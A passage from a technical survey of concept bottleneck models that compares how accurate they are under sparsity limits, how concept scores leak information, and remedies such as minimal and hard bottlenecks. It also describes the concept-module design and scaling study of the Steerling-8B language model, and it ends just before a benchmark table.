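Srivastava and colleagues measure this with the number of effective concepts (NEC), the average number of non-zero weights per class in W_f. To compare models fairly, they start training each one with a weight penalty strong enough to leave very few non-zero weights, relax the penalty until the NEC reaches a target such as 5, and then measure accuracy.

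They also tested whether people can get the same benefit by looking at only the top five concepts of a model trained without a limit. On birds, deleting all but the five largest weights for each class changed 49% of the label-free CBM's predictions and 81% of LaBo's. A list of the top five concepts would therefore have left out much of what determined the predictions.

Their own model, VLG-CBM, learns its concepts from Grounding DINO's bounding boxes. The table compares it with a label-free CBM and with a concept layer of random numbers. In each cell, the first figure is accuracy at an NEC of 5, and the second is the average accuracy over NECs of 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30.

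| Backbone and task | Random layer | Label-free CBM | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, CIFAR-10 | 67.6% / 77.5% | 84.1% / 85.4% | 88.6% / 88.6% |
| CLIP, CIFAR-100 | 29.5% / 47.2% | 56.5% / 62.2% | 65.7% / 66.5% |
| CLIP, ImageNet | 18.0% / 39.6% | 52.9% / 62.2% | 59.7% / 62.7% |
| CLIP, birds | 25.4% / 40.1% | 31.4% / 52.7% | 60.4% / 66.0% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 41.5% / 62.0% | 60.3% / 67.9% | 73.2% / 74.0% |
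| ResNet-18, birds | 68.9% / 73.4% | 53.5% / 69.1% | 75.8% / 75.8% |

A tight limit on the number of concepts per class mostly prevents a random layer from performing well. On ImageNet with CLIP, the random layer gets 18% with five concepts per class, compared with 60% for VLG-CBM. The exception is the last row, where the backbone had already learned to recognise bird species. Even random mixtures of its features therefore contain a lot of information about the species, and five of them per class beat the label-free CBM by 15 points.

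### A sparse model can still cheat

VLG-CBM barely loses accuracy as the limit tightens. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) found that this is due to its labelling step rather than the quality of its concepts. To save time, that step searches each image only for the concepts that GPT-3 listed for the image's class. If "curved orange beak" is listed for only one species, only images of that species can get a positive label for it, so learning the concept is almost the same as learning the species.

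They replaced the concept names with random ones such as "bird pizza" and retrained VLG-CBM on birds. The model came close to the unrestricted network's accuracy while using only one or two concepts per prediction. When they instead searched every image for every concept, accuracy dropped a lot for both real and random names, and real names did only slightly better than random ones when each prediction could use only a few concepts.

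De Santis and colleagues count the concepts that contribute to each prediction. An NEC of 5 with three classes allows at most 15 concepts in the whole model, which may be too few if a class is varied. ImageNet, for example, puts peeled pineapples and pineapples in a field in the same class. To calculate their number of contributing concepts (NCC), they multiply every concept's score by its weight, ignore the sign, and count how many of the largest contributions it takes to reach 95% of the total. If the contributions are 6, 3, 0.6 and 0.4, the total is 10 and the top three add up to 9.6, so the count is 3. The NCC is the average count over all images and classes.

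### Designs that try to restore the constraint

M-CBM, the model De Santis and colleagues propose, gets its concepts from the backbone. A sparse autoencoder finds features, and GPT-4.1 names each one and labels up to 1,000 images for it. A new concept layer then learns from those labels. De Santis and colleagues don't use the autoencoder's features directly as concepts, because a name is only a guess about what a feature does.

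At an NCC of 5, M-CBM reached 73.7% accuracy on birds, compared with 76.7% for the unrestricted network, and 72.2% on ImageNet, compared with 76.2%. DN-CBM reached only 60.2% on ImageNet with the same limit, although it lost almost no accuracy in the earlier comparison without one. On birds, M-CBM was more accurate than its random-word version when the NCC was between 3 and 5, but the two were about equally accurate at 10 or more. So the names help only when the limit is tight, and De Santis and colleagues say that random words still do much better than chance.

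A shorter vocabulary also helps, because the linearity problem arises only when there are many concepts. On five of six datasets, *AnyBottle* matches its opaque teacher with 16 to 60 times fewer concepts than a linear classifier on the same sparse autoencoder features. On three of the datasets, it reaches 90% of its full accuracy with 27 or fewer concepts, although two of those three have only ten classes.

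*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) removes the free classifier W_f. Its model, MM-CBM, has one layer that scores concepts in the image and another that scores them in the text of each class name. For each class, it sets negative scores to zero, multiplies the two lists concept by concept, and adds up the five largest products. It then predicts the class with the highest total. At an NEC of 5 with CLIP features, MM-CBM averaged 71.1% accuracy over four datasets, against 68.6% for VLG-CBM. With a larger version of CLIP, it trailed a plain linear classifier by 2 points on ImageNet and 9.5 on birds.

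This prevents any layer from picking arbitrary weights for each class, which is the most obvious way for predictions to stop depending on what the concepts mean. But both scoring layers are trained partly on the correct answers, so training can still change a concept's meaning to suit the task.

Shi and colleagues also tested the names more directly. When they raised the scores of the concepts that a detector had found in each test image, ImageNet accuracy rose from 81.7% to 87.1%. When they shuffled which concept each label belonged to, accuracy was 81.1%. On birds, the correct labels raised accuracy from 76.5% to 83.2%, and the shuffled ones cut it to 53.5%. Shuffling would make no difference if the names were interchangeable, so these results are much better evidence than accuracy alone that predictions depend on what the concepts mean. However, in training, the detector searched each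 image only for concepts from its correct class, as in VLG-CBM. If the test labels came from the same procedure, they would partly reveal the correct class.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* sends only yes-or-no concepts to the classifier, so the classifier can't rebuild the features from graded scores. On CIFAR-10, setting 50 randomly chosen concepts to their reference values raised this model's accuracy from 87.7% to 89.9%. The same edits lowered a label-free CBM's accuracy from 86.7% to 77.8%. The reference values came from CLIP, and forcing a graded score to one of two values may cause errors. Even so, a predictor that relied on what the concepts mean should not become less accurate when they are set to their correct values.

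### Is accuracy just the wrong test?

Defenders of CBMs can reply that high accuracy with random names is evidence about accuracy, not about the concepts in any particular model. Schmalwasser and colleagues' results on artificial images support this. A linear post-hoc CBM with perfect concepts and a VLG-CBM with very poor ones both scored 100% on the task. Linear layers let good and bad concepts reach the same task accuracy, but they don't make the concepts themselves wrong.

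Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, gave classifiers the human concept labels for each bird photograph and got at most 37.5% accuracy, far below the 70% or more commonly reported for CBMs. Some of the CBMs' extra accuracy may be legitimate, because the labels are noisy and a photograph can show how red a wing is when the label is only "red".

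A random-name result proves that a model's accuracy is no evidence that its concepts are right, and that its architecture may not restrict what information it uses. It doesn't prove that a given model's "red wing" score is wrong, because the model with random names is a different model with a different W_c. A hospital couldn't assume that a linear CBM ignores a patient's sex just because "sex" isn't on the concept list. If the backbone's features reveal the patient's sex and the list is long enough, the final layer can reconstruct it from the other scores.

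Correct scores wouldn't be enough either, because the same predictions can come with different explanations, as with the three sets of weights for "hooked beak". Beating random names is also a weak test, since even a "tail" score that mostly detects foxes would pass it.

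## Do concept scores carry information that their names leave out?

In a hypothetical set of photographs, half show bird species A and half show species B. Every bird has a black beak, so the correct label for "black beak" is always yes. A trained detector scores the concept at 0.90 for species A and 0.99 for species B, and a reader would correctly take both scores as a yes. But if the predictor multiplies the score by 100 and subtracts 95, it gets a logit of −5 for A and 4 for B, which identifies the species even though the concept is the same for both.

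Joint training encourages this kind of leakage. When the answer is yes, the usual concept loss for a score of 0.90 is −ln 0.90, or about 0.1, so the model can get every species right with only a small increase in concept loss. Unlike the linear models that could rebuild a classifier from thousands of nonsense concepts, this model needs only one concept, which it detects correctly.

### Measuring the extra information

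Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define two measures. Concept-task leakage (CTL) compares how much the model's score ĉ and the true label c reveal about the answer y:

CTL = max(0, (I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)) / H(y))

I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity provides about another. In the beak example, H(y) is 1 bit because the two species are equally common. The true concept label c never varies, so I(c; y) = 0. The score ĉ identifies the species, so I(ĉ; y) = 1 bit and CTL is 1.

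Inter-concept leakage (ICL) does the same for a pair of concepts:

ICL = max(0, (I(ĉ₁; ĉ₂) − I(c₁; c₂)) / √(H(ĉ₁) × H(ĉ₂)))

If every bird also has a long tail, and the detector scores "long tail" at 0.80 for A and 0.95 for B, each concept's score determines the other's. The true labels share no information, so ICL is also 1.

CTL measures one concept at a time, so it misses pairs of scores that reveal the species only in combination. It also subtracts amounts of information regardless of what the information is about. A score could lose half a bit about its own concept, gain half a bit about the background, and still have a CTL of zero.

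*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) avoids both problems by estimating I(y; ĉ | c), the information that all the scores together add once the true concepts are known. The estimate compares the losses of two classifiers, one trained on the true concepts and the other on the true concepts plus the scores. On synthetic data, it was generally lower when the leak was smaller. A few estimates were negative, although the true quantity cannot be, so the method is somewhat noisy. *Measuring and Addressing Information Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schoen, Abeloos and Herbin, 2025) instead measures how much irrelevant concepts contribute to a decision.

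All these comparisons depend on good reference labels. If CLIP's label for "tail" mostly reflects whether the animal is a fox, I(c; y) is already too high, and a model that copies the label perfectly gets a CTL of zero.

### A knee model with one concept

The problem became widely known in 2021. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) traced it to graded scores, which leave room for information about other concepts or the task. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) retrained the knee X-ray model with only one of its ten concepts at a time and compared it with a predictor that received that concept's true value. The table shows the error in the predicted arthritis grade for two of the concepts and for all ten together.

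| Model | Only concept 1 | Only concept 10 | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint CBM | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Sequential CBM | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Independent CBM | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Predictor given the true concepts | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.16 |

With only concept 10, the joint model did far better than a predictor given that concept's true value, and almost as well as it did with all ten concepts. Its score for concept 10 must have been mostly a prediction of the grade. Models trained with the other two methods performed much closer to the true-value predictor, because those methods don't use the task loss to train the concept detector.

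Margeloiu and colleagues also used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that affect a score, and found that the map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird. This evidence is weaker, and they suspect that saliency methods may not suit these models.

### Was there ever a bottleneck?

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that leakage follows from how CBMs are defined. The concept loss requires each variable to predict its concept, but nothing requires the variable to exclude other information. In the worst case, it could encode the entire image and still satisfy the loss.

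Their remedy, the minimal concept bottleneck model (MCBM), adds a third loss that penalises any part of a variable that its concept label can't predict. This loss reduces I(Z; X | C), the information that the variable Z holds about the image X beyond the concept C. For a yes-or-no concept, the loss is the variable's squared distance from a fixed target, 3 when the concept is present and −3 when it is absent.

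As logits, the beak scores of 0.90 and 0.99 are about 2.2 and 4.6. Training penalises their squared distances from 3, which are 0.64 and 2.56, so it pulls both towards 3 and the difference between the species shrinks. A setting called γ controls the strength of this penalty. The method also adds random noise to the variables, which makes any small remaining differences harder to detect.

To test this, the researchers withheld some factors from the concept list and checked whether the variables still revealed them. The first figure in each cell below is the share of uncertainty about the withheld factors that the variables remove, beyond what the true concepts reveal. The second is task accuracy. In Shapes3D, the rendered objects used earlier, the task is now to name the shape, and the withheld factors are the floor and wall colours.

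| Model | Shapes3D | CIFAR-10 | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained network | 45.5% / 100.0% | 19.8% / 72.1% | 3.8% / 77.4% |
| CBM | 18.1% / 100.0% | 18.5% / 73.8% | 3.8% / 77.6% |
| Concept embedding model | 15.8% / 100.0% | 27.2% / 73.1% | 3.9% / 77.5% |
| Autoregressive CBM | 18.4% / 29.7% | 18.2% / 68.9% | 3.9% / 75.5% |
| MCBM, low γ | 2.5% / 100.0% | 18.0% / 72.4% | 3.4% / 78.3% |
| MCBM, medium γ | 0.2% / 32.2% | 18.1% / 70.8% | 2.8% / 77.4% |
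| MCBM, high γ | 0.0% / 30.1% | 17.6% / 70.5% | 2.4% / 73.5% |

The Shapes3D column strongly supports the argument. The listed concepts are nearly useless for identifying the shape, and models that really depend on them reach about 30% accuracy, barely better than guessing among four shapes. The ordinary CBM reaches 100%. It also retained information about the object's orientation, which is irrelevant to the task, while all three MCBMs removed this information completely.

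The remedy does much less on photographs. Even the strongest penalty reduces the figure for CIFAR-10 only from 18.5% to 17.6%, and it lowers accuracy by 3.3 points. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that complete removal remains difficult on varied images.

The low-γ model on Shapes3D also shows a limit of the measure, which tested for leakage only in the withheld colours. The model revealed almost nothing about the floor and wall, yet it still classified every shape correctly, so plenty of information about the answer was getting through.

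### Yes-or-no scores

A simpler remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1 before passing it to the predictor, which makes the model a hard CBM. In the beak example, 0.90 and 0.99 both become 1, so the predictor can no longer tell the species from the score. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data whose concepts were uninformative by design. A model with graded scores was still highly accurate, but rounding reduced its accuracy to about 50%, as expected with uninformative concepts.

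*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* reports a similar result on photographs. With shuffled concept labels, a hard CBM scored at or near chance on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, while the label-free CBM was almost as accurate as with the true labels.

Rounded scores can still leak. The detector could answer "yes" for species A and "no" for species B, and CTL would again be 1. But half of its answers about the beak would then be wrong, and a check of concept accuracy would reveal this. Unlike a hard score, a graded score can leak without making any mistakes. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models*, warn that hard models can still leak through irrelevant concepts. Ten yes-or-no answers are enough to distinguish 1,024 classes, so small errors in many concepts could add up to significant leakage.

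The autoregressive CBM in the table is a hard model that predicts concepts one after another, so each can depend on the earlier ones. It was 2.1 points less accurate than the ordinary CBM on birds and 4.9 points less accurate on CIFAR-10. Its leakage figures, which look no better, describe the variables before rounding, but its predictor receives only the rounded values. Its 29.7% on Shapes3D is a better indication of how much leaked information reaches the predictor.

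Hard models also discard legitimate information, such as whether the detector's output made a bone spur nearly certain or only slightly more likely than not. Some developers recover the lost accuracy by adding a side channel.

### Concept embedding models

A concept embedding model (CEM) goes in the opposite direction and gives each concept much more room. For every image, it computes two vectors per concept, one for "present" (v⁺) and one for "absent" (v⁻), and mixes them according to the concept's probability p:

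concept representation = p × v⁺ + (1 − p) × v⁻

The predictor receives a vector for each concept instead of a single number. Because the vector depends on the image, the one for "black beak" can also carry information about the wing, the background or anything else that helps the prediction. This is meant to keep the model accurate when the concept list is too short.

In the comparison above, CEMs were no more accurate than ordinary joint CBMs, which already leaked heavily. On CIFAR-10, the CEMs' representations revealed much more about the withheld attributes than the CBMs' did (27.2% against 18.5%). *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a benchmark of several architectures, also reports more leakage in a CEM than in a CBM, although from only one training run. Concept-task leakage (CTL) was 0.098 against 0.052, and interconcept leakage (ICL) was 0.024 against 0.012. Parisini and colleagues treat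 concept-task leakage in CEMs as part of the design, and also find leakage between concepts.

An energy-based CBM, which scores how well concepts and answers fit together, had the best-looking results on the same benchmark, with a CTL of 0.002 and an ICL of zero, because its concept scores had no role in the prediction. *Measuring What Matters* explains that the model predicts the answer from the image, not from its concepts.

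### The case for leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues in a June 2026 position paper that trying to remove all leakage is a mistake. Since real vocabularies are usually incomplete and people want accurate models, the missing information has to reach the predictor some other way. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign when it supplies this information without interfering with the named concepts.

His definition splits each concept's representation into a part C̄ that changes when a person edits the concept, and a residue R. Benign leakage must satisfy two conditions:

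- Sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The residue holds all the information about the answer that the image contains and the concepts lack.
- Localisation: I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ), where the subscript −i means every concept except the i-th. The editable part tells the predictor as much about the answer as the true concept would.

If "four legs" were the only concept for the four animals from earlier, the residue would have to supply the missing bit of information that separates geckos from salamanders. Information about legs would have to stay in the part that people can edit.

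To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss, L_int, that penalises the predictor's errors when every concept is set to its true value during training. He proves that minimising this loss maximises sufficiency, provided that localisation already holds and the predictor is flexible enough. Localisation is too hard to optimise directly, but he expects it to emerge because networks tend to learn simple solutions, and using the supplied concept values is simpler than encoding the same information again elsewhere.

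His main test uses the bird model from earlier, whose 500 unnamed units made it about 26 points more accurate than an independent CBM with the same 22 concepts. Training with L_int also produced these results:

- The named concepts were about as accurate as the independent model's, with an AUC of 93.7% against 93.9%.
- For each species, an average of 4.31 of the five largest weights were on the same concepts as in the independent model. Two independent models with different random seeds shared 4.45, and the same leaky model without L_int shared only 2.01.
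- Correcting concepts by hand improved its predictions, which had not been true of similar models without L_int.

He even chose 22 neurons in an ordinary network and applied L_int with no concept loss. The neurons came to match their assigned concepts with an average AUC of 80.8%. (The network did still see concept labels, since L_int inserts them during training.)

These results refute the claim that leakage always makes concepts useless for correction, but they are less convincing as a defence of leaky explanations. Given the gap in accuracy, the two bird models must give different answers for at least a quarter of the photographs, even though their top five concepts are nearly identical. A list of the top five therefore leaves out much of what determines the leaky model's answers, as it did for label-free CBMs.

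Espinosa Zarlenga replies that models without leakage can't fully explain their predictions either when concepts are missing. I think this reply confuses two things.

The 22 concepts aren't enough to determine the right answer, but anyone with the concept scores and the weights can reproduce every prediction the independent CBM makes, including its mistakes. To reproduce the leaky model's predictions, they would also need 500 unnamed numbers.

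Sufficiency is also a strange requirement for something called benign, because the residue has to contain everything in the image that helps predict the answer, including shortcuts. If red-winged blackbirds in the training photographs usually sit among marsh reeds, a sufficient residue must encode the reeds. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage can make corrections fail when the data changes, and regards shortcuts as a general problem with neural networks, but resistance to shortcuts was one of the early arguments for CBMs.

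His premise that real vocabularies are incomplete is hard to dispute. But the missing information doesn't have to be inside the named scores, and his own main experiment has separate units for it. Almudévar and colleagues propose, as future work, an extra variable to hold the missing information and keep it out of the named variables. Steerling-8B's independence loss has a related aim. The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, and a separate channel at least lets an auditor measure how much of a prediction depends on unnamed information.

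### Does leakage grow with scale?

A longer vocabulary could reduce or increase leakage. It leaves out less information, so leakage would improve predictions less, but it also provides more scores that can carry extra information. In Makonnen and colleagues' synthetic data, estimated leakage was generally higher with 50 concepts than with 200. They constructed the concept scores mathematically instead of training a model to produce them, so the result is weak evidence of what a real network would learn.

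The most direct evidence for larger backbones comes from *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues, 2026), which builds CBMs that take an image and a text together, using two versions of CLIP with 110 million and 395 million parameters. Its model, f-CBM, changes joint training by adding a loss that penalises the difference between I(ĉ; y) and I(c; y), and by replacing each concept's fixed weight with a learned curve. The curve can fit an effect that levels off, for example, so the scores don't have to be distorted to make up for a predictor that is too simple.

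The table gives accuracy and CTL for news articles in four categories and birds from 15 species. CT-CBM is an earlier method that keeps only the concepts it can detect reliably.

| Model | News, smaller CLIP | News, larger CLIP | Birds, smaller CLIP | Birds, larger CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bottleneck | 98.5% | 98.5% | 91.3% | 95.8% |
| Label-free CBM | 98.1% / 0.388 | 98.3% / 0.271 | 69.8% / 0.063 | 76.7% / 0.086 |
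| CT-CBM | 98.3% / 0.377 | 98.5% / 0.281 | 70.2% / 0.029 | 77.8% / 0.065 |
| f-CBM | 97.7% / 0.005 | 98.2% / 0.004 | 79.3% / 0.026 | 85.3% / 0.045 |

With the larger backbone, leakage fell for all three methods on news and rose for all three on birds. Across these and two text-only datasets, it fell in seven of twelve comparisons and rose in five, so there is no consistent trend. Both backbones are also much smaller than an 8-billion-parameter language model.

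The leakage loss itself has little effect on accuracy for news. In a separate test, it cut CTL from 0.279 to 0.075 while accuracy fell from 98.2% to 98.0%. Early in training, the score for "athletic performance" differed between articles about food, music and technology, although the concept has no clear bearing on any of these topics. By the end, the three distributions were almost the same. On birds, however, f-CBM remains more than 10 points behind the model without a bottleneck, so Moreau and colleagues' claim that it matches opaque models holds only for the easier tasks.

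Training a model to lower CTL and then judging it by CTL is also a bit circular. Replacing the concept scores with reference values gives better evidence. On the news data, f-CBM was the only method that kept improving as more of its scores were replaced. CT-CBM got worse, which suggests that the replacements were erasing leaked information it relied on. But the reference values came from CLIP and a text-similarity model, so any class information already in them would not count as leakage.

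A low average CTL is weaker evidence against leakage when the vocabulary is larger. The news model has 195 concepts, so an average CTL of 0.005 adds up to 0.975, nearly enough to identify the category if each score leaked something different. The leaks probably overlap a lot, so the real total should be much smaller. But with the 33,732 concepts in Atlas, an average of 0.00003 would add up to about 1, and an estimate that small would be hard to distinguish from zero. A test on that many concepts would have to measure what all the scores reveal together, as Makonnen and colleagues' method does, but they tried it on no more than 200 concepts.

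## Can a large language model be trained with a concept bottleneck, and at what cost?

A model that writes text needs information that its named concepts don't capture, whereas a classifier may be able to work without it. Designers of text models therefore add a side channel to carry that information, then try to keep the model from relying mainly on it instead of the concepts.

*Concept Bottleneck Generative Models* (Ismail, Adebayo and colleagues, 2024) did this with three kinds of image-generating model, adding two losses to each model's usual one. A concept loss ties the named part of the layer to its labels, and an orthogonality loss pushes the unnamed part towards being at right angles to the named part, so that the two hold different information. *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* (2024) used the same recipe for protein sequences. *Interpretable Generative Models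 through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) objects that such methods don't scale well, because they require expensive training from scratch.

### CB-LLM: converting a finished model

In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) started from existing language models. Their first CB-LLMs classify text. ChatGPT generated between 208 and 476 concepts for each dataset, and a small sentence-comparison model scored every text against every concept. Labelling the biggest dataset with a large language model instead would have taken about 267 million queries.

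These classifiers were 1 to 5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary fine-tuned models. Sun and colleagues then matched the fine-tuned models' accuracy by adding a step called automatic concept correction, which sets a concept's score to zero unless ChatGPT listed that concept for the text's correct class. The scores therefore depend partly on the correct class, as VLG-CBM's labels did for bird photographs, so the matching accuracy is weak evidence about the concepts.

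Similarly, in an experiment with restaurant reviews, removing the concept "overpriced" changed 2,726 predictions from negative to positive, but a separate model detected a complaint about price in only 79% of those reviews.

For text generation, Sun and colleagues converted Llama 3 8B into a concept bottleneck model. The model's internal state feeds two parallel layers, one of named concepts and one of unnamed units, and a final layer uses both to choose the next token. Because the final layer could otherwise ignore the named concepts, training includes an adversarial linear classifier that predicts the concept from the unnamed layer. Training improves the classifier's predictions while adjusting the unnamed layer so that the classifier does no better than chance.

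To test this, the researchers set one concept to a high value and the others to zero, then had the model generate 100 tokens. A classifier checked whether the text matched the concept. They also measured perplexity, which is lower when the original Llama 3 8B assigns the text a higher probability. Lower perplexity usually means more fluent writing.

| Training text | Named concepts | Match, with adversary | Match, without | Perplexity, CB-LLM | Perplexity, ordinary model |
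|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 2 | 82% | 57% | 116.2 | 84.7 |
| Yelp reviews | 2 | 95% | 69% | 13.0 | 6.6 |
| News | 4 | 85% | 52% | 18.3 | 12.5 |
| Encyclopedia entries | 14 | 76% | 21% | 37.6 | 41.5 |

The adversary clearly matters. With 14 concepts and no adversary, turning up a concept did little.

Sun and colleagues write that the CB-LLM matches the ordinary model's quality, but its perplexity was about twice as high on Yelp reviews and higher on two of the other three datasets. They argue that small differences don't matter, since garbled text can reach a perplexity of 500. They may be right about fluency, but if small differences are ignored, the test can't detect a moderate loss of ability. None of these measurements covers knowledge or reasoning.

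The vocabularies are tiny, too. The concepts are simply the datasets' own labels, such as "positive" or "sport", so the largest generator has 14.

### How Steerling-8B splits a prediction

In August 2026, Guide Labs presented Steerling-8B, a model trained from the start with 33,732 named concepts. Ismail and Adebayo worked on it. The company also has a product, Clarity, built on the model, so it has a commercial interest in showing that interpretability has little downside.

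Most language models are autoregressive, which means they generate text from left to right, one token at a time. Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model. It starts with a block of 64 blank positions, fills in the ones it can predict most confidently first, and then moves on to the next block. It is trained to predict masked tokens in text. Guide Labs chose this design partly because the model learns to process text with missing words, which makes it easier to test how much each word in a prompt matters.

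For each position, the network computes an internal state h, a list of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary model would pass h straight to the last layer, which scores every token. Steerling's concept module first rewrites it as a sum:

h = k + u + ε

- k is the named part. The module gives each of the 33,732 concepts a score between 0 and 1, multiplies the score by a learned vector for that concept, and adds up the results.
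- u works the same way for 101,196 further concepts that have no labels. The model learns them for itself.
- ε is the residual, whatever remains of h after subtracting k and u.

The last layer is linear. If W_y is its list of weights for the token y, the logit splits into three terms:

logit(y) = k · W_y + u · W_y + ε · W_y

Suppose h is (3, 1) and W_y is (1, 2), so the logit is 3 + 2 = 5. If k is (2, 0), u is (0.5, 0.5) and ε is (0.5, 0.5), they contribute 2, 1.5 and 1.5 to the logit. These contributions sum exactly to the logit, as Madsen and colleagues stress.

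The decomposition would be just as exact if the concept module had learned nothing. With k and u both zero, ε would be (3, 1) and the logit would still be 5. The residual always contains whatever k and u leave out of h, so in normal use the last layer receives the same h it would have received without the module. "Bottleneck" is therefore a loose term, because in the finished model the module changes how people can account for a prediction but doesn't restrict what information reaches the output.

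The model uses the named concepts only because of how it is trained. Training randomly drops some of the residual, at a rate of 10% at first and 30% later, so the model can't always rely on it.

Guide Labs also tried removing the residual in a version with about 1.5 billion parameters. Its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible of four endings for a passage, levelled off at about 31%, compared with 36% with the residual. Guessing gives 25%, so removing the residual eliminated nearly half of the improvement over guessing. This version still had all its unnamed concepts, and a model that could use only the named ones would presumably do worse.

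### Four losses and one awkward rule

Steerling-8B's training adds up four losses with equal weights.

1. The language modelling loss measures how well the model guesses the masked tokens.
2. The concept loss compares the named concepts' scores with labels from the Atlas annotator.
3. The reconstruction loss trains u to fill in whatever is left of h once the vectors of the correctly labelled concepts have been subtracted. If u did this perfectly and the concept scores were right, the residual would be zero.
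4. The independence loss penalises correlation between k and u across tokens. It only detects linear relationships, so the two could still share information in more complicated ways.

The concept loss has to deal with a mismatch. Atlas labels chunks of about 150 tokens, while the model scores every token. Steerling-8B connects them with an "OR" rule, which counts a concept as present in a chunk if at least one token expresses it:

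chunk score = 1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂) … (1 − k_T)

Here k₁ to k_T are one concept's scores at the chunk's T tokens. Two tokens with scores of 0.5 give 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, which seems reasonable. But 150 tokens with scores of 0.005 give 1 − 0.995¹⁵⁰, or about 0.53. The model can therefore rate a concept as more likely than not to be present when no single token shows any real sign of it. To keep an absent concept's chunk score below 0.01, the average token would need a score below about 0.00007. (In practice the rule covers only the masked tokens, so the numbers are somewhat less extreme.)

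The rule also doesn't specify which token a concept should be attributed to. If a chunk is labeled "probability", a high score on the word "the" lowers the loss as much as a high score on "odds". And the formula treats every concept that the annotator didn't assign as absent, so the annotator's omissions train the model to ignore concepts that are present.

The last ingredient is teacher forcing, which often replaces the named part during training with one built from the annotator's labels. This helps because the concept scores are close to random early in training, and a last layer that relied on them would learn from noise. It also makes leakage harder, since a score that the label has replaced can't carry hidden information. Koh and colleagues' independent training always used true labels in this way. In Steerling-8B, the probability of a replacement falls from 1 to 0.5 during the main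 training run. It reaches 0 in a shorter second run, because there are no labels when people use the model. The protection against leakage therefore weakens during training and is gone by the end.

### Does the cost grow with scale?

Madsen and colleagues' main claim about capability is that the concept module shifts the scaling curve by a "small, fixed" amount rather than imposing a growing penalty. They tested this with four families of models: autoregressive and diffusion, each with and without the module.

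For each family they chose four compute budgets. At each budget they trained four to six model sizes, giving the smaller models more text so that the total computation stayed about the same. A model that is too small can't learn enough, and one that is too large sees too little text, so the loss is lowest somewhere in between. That gives a best size and a best loss for each budget. Across the four budgets, the researchers fitted two power laws:

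best size ∝ compute^a  and  best loss ∝ compute^b

The ranges in brackets are 90% confidence intervals.

| Family | Size exponent a | Loss exponent b |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 0.528 (0.503 to 0.551) | −0.060 (−0.062 to −0.058) |
| Autoregressive with concepts | 0.621 (0.580 to 0.698) | −0.070 (−0.072 to −0.067) |
| Diffusion | 0.632 (0.541 to 0.707) | −0.053 (−0.057 to −0.049) |
| Diffusion with concepts | 0.686 | −0.072 (−0.075 to −0.069) |

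The value of b differs with and without the module, and the intervals don't overlap for either type of model, so the module's effect on the loss isn't a fixed proportion. For autoregressive models, ten times as much compute cuts the loss by about 13% without concepts and 15% with them. Taken literally, these rates mean the concept models are catching up and would eventually overtake the ordinary ones.

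Madsen and colleagues don't believe that, and they have a good explanation for the steeper slope. Every model in the study carries the same library of concepts, regardless of size. In the smallest, which has about 9 million parameters of its own, the concept module makes up 89% of the total. This worsens the small models' results and makes the improvement with size look steeper than it should. Adding concepts to the autoregressive model also lowers its estimated loss with unlimited compute from 1.86 to 1.19. The same distortion probably explains that drop, since it is hard to see why naming concepts would make text so much more predictable.

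But if the small models distort the slope, the slope can't establish that the offset is fixed either. The study found no sign that the penalty grows, which is useful and goes against what many people expected. We still can't tell from the exponents how large the penalty is for a big model.

The difference between the size exponents could matter to someone planning a training run. With a thousand times the compute, the ordinary autoregressive model should be about 38 times larger, and the one with concepts about 73 times larger.

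The compute budgets in Madsen and colleagues' study also span less than the three orders of magnitude they describe. The largest listed budget is 17 times the smallest for the ordinary models and 31 times the smallest for the concept models, or at most about one and a half orders of magnitude.

Steerling-8B is a better test, since it used about 250 times as much compute as the largest budget in the study. A formula fitted only to the small models, with separate terms for model size and amount of text, predicted a loss of 2.61, and the actual loss was 2.72. The gap of 0.11 nats (units of loss based on natural logarithms) means that the model typically gave the correct token about 10% less probability than predicted. A straight-line extrapolation was much less accurate, predicting 2.25.

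This is a decent forecast for such a large extrapolation, although both predictions were too optimistic. It shows that developers can estimate a concept model's loss before training it. Measuring how the concepts affect loss at this size would require an otherwise identical 8-billion-parameter model without them, which the paper doesn't report.

### What the 8-billion-parameter model can do

The main run took 21 days on 320 A100 chips and covered 1.2 trillion tokens. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, peaked around the middle of the run and then fell by about a quarter. Guide Labs attributes the drop to its masking schedule, which by the end hid about 80% of the tokens and left the model little context. The corpus also contained little mathematics and code.

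A second run of 150 billion tokens fixed the schedule and added more of both. MMLU rose from about 30% to 46%, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose from 14% to 44%.

The table below gives average scores for the resulting base model on seven benchmarks and for a version trained to follow instructions on six benchmarks. The other models used 2 to 16 times as much compute.

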